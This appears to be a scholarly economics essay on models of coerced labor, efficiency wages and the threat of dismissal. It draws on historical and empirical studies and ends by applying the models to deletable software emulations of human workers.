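Trade in slaves moves workers to the most productive employers, who will pay the most for them and also coerce them the most. In the table, selling a worker from an employer for whom success is worth 4 to one for whom it is worth 8 lowers the worker's payoff by a further 0.14. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that such trade always makes coerced workers worse off on average if the price of output stays the same, and that it can even lower the total payoff. This result leaves out the much larger harm of the Atlantic trade, which brought new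 people into slavery.

In the model, coercion also affects which skills a worker wants to learn. A skill that is useful only in the current job raises the value of success, so the employer responds with more guns and the worker ends up worse off. A skill that is useful elsewhere raises the outside option, and the worker gains more than its full value. Coerced workers therefore have a reason to avoid getting better at their jobs, and even to sabotage the employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as another explanation for Fenoaltea's observation that slaves mostly did work that needed effort rather than care. If careful work depends on skills specific to the job, slaves have no reason to learn them, whether or not fear also makes people careless.

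So far, punishment has cost the employer nothing. If lowering the worker's utility by one unit costs the employer λ, as in Xu Lee's model, each unit of guns in the running example still saves 0.9 in pay but adds 0.1λ to the average cost of beatings. The employer then buys only 0.6 units when λ is 3 and none when λ is 9, at which point it would also stop beating the worker. Making punishment more costly therefore makes guns less useful too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that their main predictions still hold when punishment is costly, provided that each further unit of punishment costs no more than the one before. This condition could easily fail, for example if severe beatings disable workers and mild ones do not.

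### Prosecuting workers who left

Until 1875, British employers could use the criminal law to coerce workers. Under Master and Servant law, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime, punishable from 1823 by up to three months of hard labour. Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, count more than 10,000 prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875, more than for petty theft. Most were against workers who had left before their contracts ended. Employers usually wanted these workers back, and magistrates often threatened them with prison until they agreed to return.

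Naidu and Yuchtman tested whether employers prosecuted workers more when they needed labour more. They used records from 219 districts in England and Wales to see whether prosecutions rose when the prices of cotton textiles, iron and coal went up. These prices were set in large markets, so no single employer controlled them. A high coal price should also matter most in districts with coal mines. They compared each district with itself over time and removed changes common to the whole country.

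The average district had 48 prosecutions a year. A 25% rise in the relevant price added about 16 prosecutions in iron-producing counties, almost 7 in coal-producing ones, and about 10 in the county with the most textile workers. Prosecutions for vagrancy and begging, which the police brought, did not respond to these prices, so it is less likely that courts were just busier or harsher during booms.

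After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose faster in the counties that had used them most. Wages rose by roughly an extra 1% to 1.5% in a county with 70% more prosecutions per person, though the immediate effects are smaller in estimates that account for the previous year's wages.

In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced all the regression tables and then varied the methods. The results held in half of their checks, and the test statistics averaged 74% of their original size. The findings weakened when they compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, and when they allowed each region its own good and bad years. The second check matters because coal and iron were concentrated in certain regions, where something else may have changed during the same booms.

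Even if the estimates are right, they fit the theory of guns only loosely. In that theory, a boom should increase coercion by raising the price of output, but reduce it by raising the wages workers could get elsewhere. Naidu and Yuchtman explain the prosecutions by the higher outside wages alone. In their model, workers leave when another employer offers more, and their employer prosecutes to get them back. Better alternatives therefore lead to more coercion, the opposite of what Acemoglu and Wolitzky predict.

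The difference arises because these workers had accepted the job freely and the law then stopped them from leaving. This kind of coercion can benefit both sides. A worker who dislikes risk may want a steady wage in good years and bad, but no employer will promise one if workers can leave whenever wages rise elsewhere. Some workers did want long contracts. When coal owners replaced annual contracts with monthly ones in 1844, the miners asked for six-month contracts. Unions later campaigned against the penalties, partly because employers could use them against strikers. The timing of the threat matters because a penalty for leaving, unlike a penalty for refusing to start, can be part of a bargain that the worker wanted.

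### Plague in Estonia and sugar in the West Indies

Estonian serfdom gives a more direct test of Domar's idea. Raster (*Contagious coercion*, 2023) collected thousands of records of the work that serfs owed their lords, and compared manors that lost many people to three plagues between 1605 and 1712 with manors that lost few. The last plague killed an estimated 57% of the population. Deaths varied greatly from place to place and were unrelated to a long list of earlier local conditions, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

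Where the plague killed more people, lords demanded substantially more work from the survivors. The effect was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky would predict. Serfs in most of Estonia had poor alternatives because the German-speaking landowners also controlled access to the towns and helped each other recover runaways. The records show how much work lords demanded but not how much they spent on making escape harder, so they are a better test of the theory's predicted outcome than of its mechanism.

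Employers can also try to make workers' alternatives worse. After emancipation in 1838, sugar planters in the British West Indies lobbied for policies that made life outside the plantations harder, such as evicting and jailing people who farmed land without title, according to *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, a study of 14 islands up to 1913. Geography limited their success. VoxEU reports that sugar exports fell dramatically on islands where freed slaves had other options, while plantations continued to prosper on islands such as Antigua and Barbados, where freed slaves had few.

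In the basic model, each employer buys its own guns. In the West Indies, the state supplied them, and every planter benefited whether or not he had lobbied. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that individual coercion depends on institutions that allow it, and that a full account would have to explain the politics. Lobbying may lead to less coercion than the basic model predicts if each planter leaves the effort to others, or to more if taxpayers cover the cost.

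### Why armed groups abduct children

Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, object that models of coerced labour assume an employer has some control over what happens to workers who escape. Rebel leaders often have no state to help them, and their groups seldom control territory or courts, so they rely on threats and rewards inside the group. Beber and Blattman also doubt that recruits, especially children, know their alternatives as well as these models assume. They further criticize the models for not letting the cost of coercion vary, but this is unfair to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who analyze what happens when guns become cheaper.

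Beber and Blattman's model extends Chwe's. A leader chooses between recruiting an adult and a child, who is a less able fighter, and sets a reward for success and a punishment for failure. If the two differed only in ability, the leader would always choose the adult. The leader recruits the child only if children are easier to indoctrinate or have worse alternatives, or believe they do because the leader has lied to them. Both reasons matter more when punishment costs the leader little. Blattman writes in a blog post that if punishing costs as much as rewarding, a leader does better to pay able people than to coerce less able ones.

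The evidence comes mainly from the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people in northern Uganda. Beber and Blattman surveyed 1,360 young people from the region, of whom 688 had been abducted. Only 5% of the abducted males said the group had ever rewarded them, and 12% of all abductees said it had forced them to harm their own family.

The group abducted people of different ages almost indiscriminately and treated them similarly at first, so their responses can be compared. Younger abductees stayed longer. The average stay was 9.4 months, and each additional year of age at abduction shortened it by about 0.7 months. Older abductees were more likely to plan their escape and to know where they were when they ran. Children also waited longer to receive a gun, which supports the assumption that they were worse fighters.

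A child who does not know the way home has a poor outside option. Misinformation thus has the same effect as guns, but it costs the leader almost nothing. Beber and Blattman therefore recommend counter-propaganda and escape training, which are also cheap, alongside the usual efforts to punish commanders.

A serious gap in the survey is that it covers only people who came back, and 29% of the abducted men and boys in the sample households had died or never returned. If younger captives were more likely to die trying to escape, those deaths may explain some of the difference in how long survivors stayed. The comparison across African rebel groups is weaker still. Groups that recruited by force had two to three times as many child soldiers as groups that did not, but Blattman prefaces this result with "If you hold your nose and believe the data".

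## The threat of dismissal as a punishment

Most employers today are not allowed to beat their workers, but nearly all can fire them. In 1833, mill owners already named dismissal as a punishment far more often than fines or beatings. Dismissal only hurts a worker who is better off in the job than out of it, so an employer who relies on it has to make the job worth keeping. Economists call a wage that does this an efficiency wage. Rasmusen traces the idea to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) introduced the standard model in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* to explain why some people who want to work at the going wage cannot find a job.

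### The no-shirking condition

In this model, the employer can't infer effort from output and relies on a supervisor, who sometimes catches workers shirking and never accuses anyone who is working. Workers earn the same wage, w, whether they work or shirk. Effort lowers a worker's utility by e per year. The supervisor catches shirkers at a rate of q per year, so if q is 0.5, a shirker goes two years on average before being caught. Workers also leave for reasons unrelated to effort, such as moving away, at a rate of b per year. They discount the future at a rate of r per year.

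The model gives each situation a lifetime value: V_N for an employed worker who makes the effort, V_S for an employed shirker and V_U for someone unemployed. Each value works like the price of an asset. The yearly interest on it must equal the yearly income plus any expected gain or loss:

rV_N = w − e + b(V_U − V_N)

rV_S = w + (b + q)(V_U − V_S)

The shirker saves e but loses the job more often. The worker makes the effort only if V_N is at least as large as V_S, and solving the two equations gives the lowest wage at which this is true:

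w ≥ rV_U + (r + b + q)e/q

This is the no-shirking condition. The term rV_U is the flow value of unemployment, or what unemployment is worth to the worker per year, including the prospect of finding another job.

A simpler argument leads to the same place. A worker who shirks for one day saves a day's worth of e and runs a day's worth of the risk q of losing the job. Shirking doesn't pay if q times the loss is at least e, so

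loss from dismissal ≥ e/q

In the running example, the gap between the payoffs for success and failure had to be at least c/(p₁ − p₀). The new condition has the same form, but the chance of getting caught replaces p₁ − p₀, the amount by which effort raises the chance of success.

Suppose effort costs 4 per year, the supervisor catches shirkers at a rate q of 0.5, the discount rate is 0.05 and the separation rate is 0.15. The loss from dismissal must be at least 4/0.5 = 8, and the wage must exceed the flow value of unemployment by (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.15) × 8 = 5.6. Of this, 4 compensates the worker for the effort and 1.6 is rent. If q is only 0.1, the loss must be at least 40 and the wage must exceed the flow value of unemployment by 12, of which 8 is rent. The employer would therefore pay up to 6.4 per worker per year for supervision that raised q from 0.1 to 0.5.

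Threatening a loss of 8 costs the employer only 1.6 per year because a worker who behaves well this year still has the job to lose next year. The employer has to cover interest on the 8 and the risk that the worker will leave anyway, which together come to 20% a year. Workers in short jobs are harder to motivate for the same reason. If the separation rate were 0.95, so that jobs lasted about a year, the wage would have to exceed the flow value of unemployment by 12 even with the better supervisor.

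Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that an employer fires every shirker it catches. In their model, the employer could instead cut the shirker's wage, but a worker on a lower wage has less to lose and would shirk again. Firing costs the employer nothing, since an identical worker is available at the same wage.

### Why the threat needs unemployment

If a worker who loses a job can start an identical one the next day, V_U equals the value of having a job. The loss from dismissal is then zero, so every worker shirks. Raising wages everywhere doesn't help, because the next job would pay the higher wage too.

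A single employer could get workers to put in effort by paying more than other employers. But every employer has the same reason to raise wages, and once they all have, no job pays more than another. Labour now costs more, so employers hire fewer people. Dismissal then punishes workers by making them wait for another job.

The loss from dismissal is

(w − e − unemployment benefits) / (a + b + r)

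where a is the rate at which unemployed people find work. When jobs are easy to find, a is large and the loss is small. If unemployment is steady, as many people must find jobs as leave them, which makes a + b equal to b divided by the unemployment rate.

To see how much unemployment this requires, suppose a diligent worker produces 27 per year, the average in the running example, and an idle worker produces nothing. Suppose also that there are no unemployment benefits and that employers compete until the wage reaches 27. A worker is then 23 per year better off employed than unemployed. When q is 0.5, the required loss is 8, so the unemployment rate must be 5.3%, and finding a new job takes about four and a half months on average. When q is 0.1, the unemployment rate must be 29%, and the average wait is two years and eight months.

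This unemployment is involuntary. The people without jobs would work for less than 27, but no employer believes they would make the effort at a lower wage. Rasmusen writes that the hungry workers at the factory gates perform a socially valuable function, "but they mustn't be paid for it!" Unemployment benefits of 5 per year, financed by taxes that don't fall on employers, would raise the unemployment rate in the example from 5.3% to 6.8%, because workers would lose less if they were dismissed.

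Shapiro and Stiglitz show that employers in the model have no reason to make dismissal less painful, so they offer the lowest unemployment benefits the law allows, however much workers dislike risk. Because there is already a queue for jobs, generous benefits wouldn't help a firm recruit and would weaken the threat of dismissal. The model thus gives an argument for compulsory unemployment insurance, even though insurance raises unemployment.

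Each employer's decisions also affect discipline at other employers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one employer's guns make escape worse for other employers' workers. When a firm in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model hires an unemployed worker, dismissal becomes slightly less frightening for workers at other firms. The firm ignores this effect, which is one reason the market doesn't generally produce the best level of unemployment.

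The model may also explain why employers turn away people who seem overqualified. Someone with excellent alternatives would soon find another job after being fired, so the threat of dismissal deters them less. Rasmusen notes that trustworthiness can matter more than talent, and in this model a worker with few other prospects is more trustworthy.

### Adding pain to the condition

Unemployment need not supply the whole loss. Shapiro and Stiglitz list other costs of losing a job, such as moving expenses and skills that are useless elsewhere, and point out that workers might make the effort even at full employment if these costs were high enough. A beating for shirkers fits into the condition in the same way. If the employer also inflicts a penalty worth P on anyone the supervisor catches, the condition becomes

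loss from dismissal + P ≥ e/q

Pain and job rent therefore substitute for each other one for one. An employer who can inflict one more unit of pain can make the job one unit less valuable and still get the same effort. When e is 4 and q is 0.5, pain and rent must add up to 8.

| Pain for a caught shirker | Loss from dismissal needed | Wage above the flow value of unemployment | Unemployment in the market example |
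|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 4.0 | 0% |

In the last row, the worker would make the effort even though they could immediately get an identical job. The threat of dismissal would not motivate them, but the threat of pain does because it does not depend on what happens to them afterwards.

The third column shows what one employer must pay when the value of unemployment is fixed. That employer gains from pain and the worker loses the rent. The last column shows the whole market, where competition keeps the wage at 27. There, pain leaves workers better off on average because they spend less time unemployed and nobody shirks, so the supervisor never catches anyone. This resembles the cases in Chwe's model where pain adds to the total value of the job. As in those cases, workers must be free to leave and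 employers must whip only shirkers.

The result also depends on a supervisor who never makes mistakes. Suppose the employer instead punishes failures, which occur at a rate of 0.5 per year for shirkers and 0.1 for diligent workers, as in the running example. The loss from dismissal and the pain must now add up to 4/0.4 = 10, the same gap as before. With dismissal alone, the wage must exceed the flow value of unemployment by 7. With a beating that causes pain of 10 and no dismissals, the wage must exceed it by 5, of which 4 compensates the worker for effort and 1 for the risk of an undeserved beating.

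Pain thus saves this employer 2 per worker per year, before counting the cost of the beatings. If each unit of pain costs the employer λ, the beatings cost λ per year on average, so pain is cheaper only when λ is below 2. The threshold was 9 in the one-off job, where the employer has to pay a bonus for every success. It is lower in a lasting job because the same rent keeps the worker honest year after year, which makes the alternative to pain cheaper.

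Replacement costs, however, favor pain over dismissal, because an employer has to replace a fired worker but not a beaten one, unless the beating is disabling. If a replacement costs the employer 27, a year's output, then dismissing unlucky workers costs 2.7 per year, and pain is cheaper whenever λ is below 4.7. Employers therefore have more reason to use pain when workers are more expensive to replace.

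### Why workers don't buy their jobs

The rent in these models is odd because people queue for a job worth 8 more to them than unemployment, yet the employer doesn't charge them 8 for it.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, had already dealt with this problem for officials such as police officers and auditors. Olken sets out their model in *Corruption Lecture*. An official earns a wage and can take a bribe. If the bribe is detected, the official loses the job and earns only the outside wage. If it isn't, the official keeps the bribe. If an undetected official also keeps the wage, and the bribe is worth 4, a one in two chance of detection keeps the official honest only when the wage is at least 4 above the outside wage. With a one in ten chance, the wage has to be at least 36 above. Becker and Stigler proposed that officials post a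 bond, which they would forfeit for misconduct.

Lorne Carmichael used this as an objection to Shapiro and Stiglitz in 1985. If workers can post bonds, the threat of losing the bond can replace unemployment as the deterrent to shirking, and wages can fall until everyone has a job. In the example with q at 0.5, the employer could charge new workers 8 and then pay them 5.6 above the flow value of unemployment. The extra 1.6 per year is worth 8 over the expected life of the job, so workers gain nothing by being hired and have no reason to queue for the job. Once hired, though, they would lose 8 by being fired, so the employer gets the effort without giving up any rent.

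Bonds exist where the party posting them has money or can find a guarantor. Rasmusen mentions that contractors building San Francisco's BART rail system had to post bonds for 100% of their performance. Bonds are rare for ordinary workers, partly because of limited liability. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a lack of money matters most when shirking is hard to detect, because the bond then has to be large. Borrowing the money doesn't help if the worker can go bankrupt, because a worker who can escape the debt has little to fear from losing the bond.

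A deposit, a job rent and a beating can each supply part of the same required loss:

deposit + job rent + pain ≥ e/q

An employer prefers the deposit. If the worker is poor, the employer has to choose between the other two.

#### Low pay at the start

A worker without savings could still pay for the job by accepting low wages early in return for high wages later. The employer would in effect hold the forgone wages as a deposit. Many economists thought this saved Carmichael's argument, since pay does tend to rise with seniority.

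Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, showed that deferred pay alone doesn't fully prevent shirking. They treat deferred pay as a trust fund that the worker forfeits when fired. To prevent shirking, the fund must hold at least e/q at every moment, but it is empty on the first day. If the whole career pays no more than the worker could earn elsewhere, a new worker has nothing to lose and will shirk until the fund has grown large enough.

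Suppose the worker could earn 10 per year elsewhere for a career of 40 years, q is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The fund must hold 40. Even if the employer pays nothing until retirement, the fund takes four years to reach that level. The employer then pays 400 in total for 36 years of effort, or 11.1 per year. Promising 440 at retirement is slightly better for the employer, because the extra 40 induces effort from the start, at a cost of 11 per year. Akerlof and Katz prove that a premium of exactly e/q is the cheapest policy in their basic model.

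The margin is thin, however, and it depends on shirkers producing nothing. In the running example, an idle worker produces 15 and a diligent worker 27. If that holds here, the four idle years yield as much as about 2.2 diligent years, and deferred pay without a premium costs only about 10.5 for each diligent year's output. The premium would then never be worth paying. Even in a career of four years or less, when a worker without the premium would idle throughout, a diligent year's output would cost the employer 18, compared with at least 20 with the premium. Akerlof and Katz acknowledge that a firm may do best to let new workers shirk if shirkers produce something and careers are long, or if new workers would produce little anyway. Their result is more convincing for jobs in which an idle worker is useless or does damage.

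Poverty also limits deferred pay in a way their model leaves out. A worker with no savings cannot live for four years without pay, so the employer has to pay at least enough for food and rent. The fund therefore grows more slowly than in the example.

*Relational Contracts, Limited Liability, and Employment Dynamics* (Fong and Li, 2009) models an employer who designs a worker's whole career but must pay at least a minimum wage each period. The employer sees only results, which are affected by luck. When the job is valuable enough, the best contract starts with a probation period at the minimum wage. The employer then dismisses workers who did badly and gives tenure to those who did well, whom it motivates with bonuses from then on. The employer prefers to reward early success with job security because security makes a profitable relationship last longer, while a bonus only transfers money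 to the worker. Probation recovers only part of the worker's rent.

Fong and Li give the example of Henry Ford, who introduced a wage of five dollars a day but required workers to first serve six months at the market wage of about $2.50. This initial period couldn't be too long, because workers already feared that Ford would fire them just before it ended.

#### Whether the employer would keep the deposit

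An employer who keeps forfeited deposits is tempted to cheat, as with fines. Shapiro and Stiglitz consider this a more fundamental problem with deposits than the worker's lack of money. They point out that deferred pay has the same weakness, because a firm can save money by firing senior workers just before their high wages begin. A firm's reputation gives workers some protection, but applicants often can't tell which of its past dismissals were fair.

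An efficiency wage gives the employer less reason to cheat, because a firm that fires a diligent worker gains nothing when it has to pay the replacement the same wage. Dickens and colleagues observe that the courts that strike down large penalties generally treat firing a shirker as a legitimate business decision, even when the worker loses far more in seniority pay than the shirking cost the firm. Dismissal is therefore often the only severe punishment a modern employer can legally use.

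Critics can reply that firms have subtler ways to recover the rent, such as making new workers buy their own uniforms or do menial tasks. Dickens and colleagues answer that, by the same logic, firms would respond to a minimum wage by making jobs worse until no one queued for them, yet data on job applications indicate that queues remain. They suggest that selling jobs would make recruitment harder and would offend workers, as harsh penalties do.

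MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) work out every arrangement that a firm and a worker could sustain without a court, which avoids the dispute about which contracts to allow. An arrangement can be sustained only if the two sides together gain enough from continuing the relationship rather than ending it. This requirement is weaker than Shapiro and Stiglitz's, because the side with something to lose could be the firm instead of the worker. The firm would then have a reason to honour promises of bonuses.

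The objection therefore shows that hard-to-see effort does not always lead to a job rent. The rent survives when workers are poor or employers are untrustworthy, which is also when workers have the most to fear from an employer who is allowed to use force.

### The job rent as a source of power

In 1985, the economist Samuel Bowles published a model of the same family and drew the political conclusion that the job rent gives the employer power over the worker, who will obey orders to avoid losing the rent. CORE's *The labor discipline model*, from an economics curriculum that Bowles helped to create, calls this rent the employment rent and equates it with the cost of losing the job.

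The threat of dismissal gives an employer power over a worker when the job carries a rent. The worker would lose 8, while the employer, who has a queue of identical applicants, would lose nothing. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that employers have no special power. They compared an employer telling a worker what to do to a customer telling a grocer what to sell, since either side can only stop dealing with the other. This is right when the worker can immediately get an identical job, because being fired then harms the worker no more than losing one customer harms a grocer.

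The rent also limits this power. A worker with 8 to lose will submit to a single unexpected demand, such as a weekend of unpaid work or putting up with a supervisor's harassment, if it is no worse than losing 8. If the employer keeps making such demands, the worker comes to expect them. The job is then worth less to the worker, dismissal hurts less, and the worker starts to shirk, so an employer who wants both effort and favours eventually has to pay for the favours.

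Unlike dismissal, pain can be used to threaten a worker who earns no rent, and making the job worse does not weaken the threat. Someone who obeys for fear of losing a good job is better off than if the job had not existed, while a worker who obeys for fear of a beating may have gained nothing from the job. Bowles's argument is a good reason not to treat every voluntary job as a relationship between equals, but the two kinds of threat are not equivalent just because both produce obedience.

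CORE's account of the model also gives the example of restaurant owners who can get a chef to work either by watching her more closely or by making the job more valuable to her. Closer supervision lets them pay her less, so technology that makes monitoring cheaper can reduce the rent even if nobody's productivity changes.

### Tests of the threat

The theory predicts that workers shirk less when they have more to lose. This is hard to test because firms set their own wages, and a firm that pays well may also choose better workers or manage them better.

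*An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis* (Cappelli and Chauvin, 1991) avoids part of this problem by comparing plants belonging to one large American car manufacturer. The company paid similar wages at every plant under a union agreement, but wages outside the plants varied a lot between towns. Plants with a larger premium over local wages had fewer disciplinary dismissals.

That is what the model predicts if dismissals rise and fall with shirking. But a plant can also have few dismissals because its managers are lenient or don't look hard for shirking. Towns with low wages may differ in other ways that affect discipline, such as who applies for factory work.

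More recently, Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2021), in *Minimum Wage and Individual Worker Productivity*, measured output directly among salespeople at an American retailer with more than 2,000 stores. The salespeople are paid partly on commission, and the employer tops up anyone whose average hourly pay falls below the minimum wage. The data cover 70 increases in state and local minimum wages. Coviello and colleagues compared stores on either side of a border where only one side had an increase, and followed the same individuals over time, so the results don't simply reflect better workers taking the jobs.

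A higher minimum wage should have two opposite effects on these workers' incentives. It weakens the reward for selling more, because someone who sells little gets topped up anyway. It also makes the job more valuable, which makes dismissal a stronger threat. In the running example, a worker who gets 10 for success and 0 for failure has just enough reason to make the effort. If the law sets a minimum of 4, a worker who fails still gets 4, the gap shrinks to 6, and pay alone no longer motivates the worker. The employer can restore the incentive by firing workers who fail, provided that losing the job costs them at least 4.

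The second effect was stronger at the retailer. In an earlier draft, Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2019) estimated that a one-dollar increase in the minimum wage raised sales per hour by 4.5%. Sales rose most, and termination rates fell most, among workers whose pay most often had to be topped up to the minimum. Extra sales bring these workers the least extra pay, so a theory based on commissions alone would predict the opposite.

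In the model, a better job makes no difference to effort if nobody would notice shirking. When stores had few supervisors per worker, an increase in the minimum wage reduced productivity. Coviello and colleagues use this result to reconcile two earlier studies of farm workers, in which a higher minimum wage made tomato pickers more productive and strawberry pickers less so. According to the summary of *Minimum Wage and Worker Productivity* (2022), from the same project, the productivity gains came mostly when unemployment was high and a fired worker would have waited longest for another job.

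Gratitude could also make better-paid people work harder, but it wouldn't obviously depend on the number of supervisors or on the unemployment rate. But the evidence on supervision is weaker than the evidence on the minimum wage, because nobody assigned supervisors to stores at random. A store short of supervisors may have other problems that also affect how its staff respond.

In the published version, Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2022) report that profits fell after the minimum wage increase despite higher productivity, and they estimate that workers became better off. This fits the theory reasonably well, because an employer already paying the lowest wage that prevents shirking has nothing to gain from a law that makes it pay more, even if some workers respond by selling more.

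*The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, by Emanuel and Harrington, finds that a raise of one dollar an hour, or 5.5%, halved the rate at which workers left their jobs retrieving boxes in a firm's warehouses. Workers clearly valued the higher pay, so they had more to lose if they were dismissed. But the lower departure rate does not by itself show that the threat of dismissal made anyone work harder, because people stay in better jobs whether or not they fear dismissal, and the firm did not systematically track individual productivity.

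None of these studies measures the required loss e/q, which would require observing how much workers dislike effort and how often supervisors catch them shirking. They also do not test whether job rent and pain substitute for each other, since none of the employers could legally beat workers.

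## What cheap deletion changes in each model

A fired worker can look for another job. If the worker were a computer program, the employer could delete it instead and start a copy in its place. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers workers of this kind, called emulations, which are software models of human brains that behave enough like the originals to do almost any mental work.

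The original papers on pain, coercion and dismissal do not discuss deletion. The predictions below come from putting a deletable worker into the same equations and running example.

### Three quantities behind "cheap to delete"

The phrase "cheap to delete" runs together three quantities that can move separately:

- The replacement cost, R, is what the employer loses by removing one worker and putting another in the same place. For a copied worker, this includes the computer time needed to start a saved copy and the value of anything the deleted worker had learned since the save.
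- The loss from deletion, D, is what the worker loses by its own preferences. A worker who exists but has no work, pay or pain has a utility of 0, so deletion gives it −D.
- The cost of punishing, λ, now has to include any damage that the punishment does to the worker's later output.

Copying makes R small but has no direct effect on D. A newly started copy may cost almost nothing to replace and still dread deletion as much as a human dreads death, while the only copy of an expert may be very expensive to replace and not mind deletion.

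### Fines still require savings

The replacement cost does not affect the rent a worker earns under limited liability. An employer cannot collect a fine from a penniless worker, however many copies are ready to take over. An employer who can use only pay must therefore still offer 10 for success and 0 for failure.

Copying can make workers poorer, because it duplicates their skills but not their money. A worker with savings of 5 can pay the fine in the running example, so the employer pays it only 4 on average. If that worker becomes ten copies who share the savings equally, each can pay a fine of only 0.5, and the employer pays each copy 8.5 on average. Beatings would lower this to about 4.5 if they cost nothing to administer. An employer that had no reason to use pain on the original would therefore have a reason to use it on the copies.

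### When refusing means deletion

In Chwe's model, the employer uses pain on workers with bad alternatives. If a worker who refuses the job is deleted, its outside option is −D. In the running example, the employer can rely on pain alone once D reaches 5. A worker who does not mind deletion has an outside option of 0, so the employer has to pay it 5 for success and can threaten a beating with a disutility of 5 for failure.

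If success is worth only 11, the employer lets a worker who does not mind deletion stay idle, because idleness yields 5.5 and effort only 5.4. The employer demands effort from a worker whose D is 5 or more, because that worker needs no pay and effort then yields 9.9.

The option of deletion limits the use of pain, however. The pain-only scheme leaves the worker at −5 on average, so a worker whose D is 3 would choose deletion over the job. A worker whose D is 8 would accept the job, but if it failed, it would rather be deleted than take a beating worth 10.

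Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse workers who can run away before starting work or after a bad result. If workers can escape by choosing deletion at any time, no beating can be worse for them than D.

| Loss from deletion | If the worker cannot exit after failing | If the worker can exit after failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | paid 5, or a beating worth 5 | paid 10, or nothing |
| 3 | paid 2, or a beating worth 8 | paid 7, or a beating worth 3 |
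| 5 | paid 0, or a beating worth 10 | paid 5, or a beating worth 5 |
| 8 | paid 0, or a beating worth 10 | paid 2, or a beating worth 8 |
| 10 | paid 0, or a beating worth 10 | paid 0, or a beating worth 10 |

In the first three rows, being able to exit after failing is worth 5 to the worker, so the employer has a strong reason to block the exit. An employer who runs the computer can easily do this by giving the worker no way to delete itself, or by restoring it from a backup if it does.

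Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion still lowers the total payoff in this setting, as long as it doesn't reduce the payoff from leaving midway by more than it reduces the payoff from refusing at the start. An employer who accepts refusals but blocks later exits violates that condition. If success is worth 20 and D is 0, blocking the exit raises the total payoff from 10 to 13.5, just as whipping did in Chwe's model.

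It also matters why refusal leads to deletion. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects wages for emulations to fall until they barely cover the cost of existing. An emulation with no savings then couldn't pay for its computer if it turned down work. Chwe's model fits an employer who merely takes advantage of this, but an employer who deletes workers for refusing, so that others will accept, is using coercion.

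In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson also points out that copies can agree to the terms of their lives, including when they will end, before they exist. This would protect a copy better than a choice between work and deletion, because an original who refuses to make the copy goes on living. But the protection depends on the original caring what happens to the copy. An original who collects the pay and expects to feel none of the pain is like the parents who chose harsh mills for the higher wages.

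### Cheap replacement lowers the cost of punishing

The employer can replace a worker that punishment damages, so the damage never costs the employer more than R. This limit matters most for work that depends heavily on luck. One example is the noisier task, which succeeds half the time with effort and a tenth of the time without, when the worker's D is at least 9.

Suppose a beating with a disutility of 10 leaves a human worker unable to do the next task. The employer loses 15 in output, so λ is 15/10, or 1.5. Punishing costs less than rewarding in this task only if λ is below 1, so the employer instead pays 10 for success. The worker gets 1 on average after the cost of effort.

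If the employer can instead replace the injured worker with a saved copy for 2, λ falls to 0.2. The employer then pays nothing and threatens the beating. Half the diligent workers fail and are beaten, and the average payoff falls to −9. Cheap replacement does not bring λ to zero, because a computer running a worker in pain is not running a productive one.

Cheap replacement also makes deletion a cheaper punishment. Deleting a worker costs the employer R and lowers the worker's utility by D, so the employer pays R/D for each unit of utility the worker loses.

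Deletion is all or nothing, but the employer can vary how often it deletes. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 6*, asks students what happens if a firm fires a caught shirker only some of the time. The worker's expected loss is then the loss from being fired times the chance of being fired. If D is 1,000, the employer in the running example can create the gap of 10 by deleting one in every hundred workers who fail. Even if a replacement costs 27, the output of a whole task, the employer's cost is only 0.027 per unit of utility the worker loses.

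Deletion is a cheap threat mostly because the worker dreads it. If D is only 0.1, deletion is a poor punishment however cheap replacement is, because the penalty cannot exceed 0.1 and the job requires a gap of 10. With R at 1, deletion is also more expensive than rewards, since each unit of lost utility costs the employer 10 and rewards are cheaper once that cost exceeds 9.

The prediction that an employer will use pain on workers who dread deletion needs qualifying, because the employer would rather threaten them with deletion whenever R/D is below λ. Cheap replacement lowers both R/D and λ, so it can make an employer switch from pay to pain or from pain to deletion.

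Employers may also know more about copied workers. Shulman suggests they could put copies through staged situations and observe their software directly. If the employer misjudges effort one time in ten, punishing costs less than rewarding as long as λ is below 9. If it misjudges only one time in a hundred, that limit rises to 99. The employer would therefore threaten punishment in more jobs but carry it out on fewer diligent workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in their model, an employer who could observe effort perfectly would never have to punish anyone.

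### Deletion as a substitute for guns

An employer who controls the computer can make refusal worse for the worker by D almost for free, without buying guns. In the running example, only the first 5 units of this threat help the employer, because pay is then zero and the worker is already making the only effort the example allows.

If the worker can choose any level of effort, the employer can use all of D. The table uses the earlier example, in which each halving of the chance of failure is equally burdensome for the worker, success is worth 4, and the employer loses nothing by punishing. The worker cannot exit after failing.

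| Loss from deletion | Chance of success | Average pay | Beating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1.37 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0 | 55 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0 | about 1,100 |

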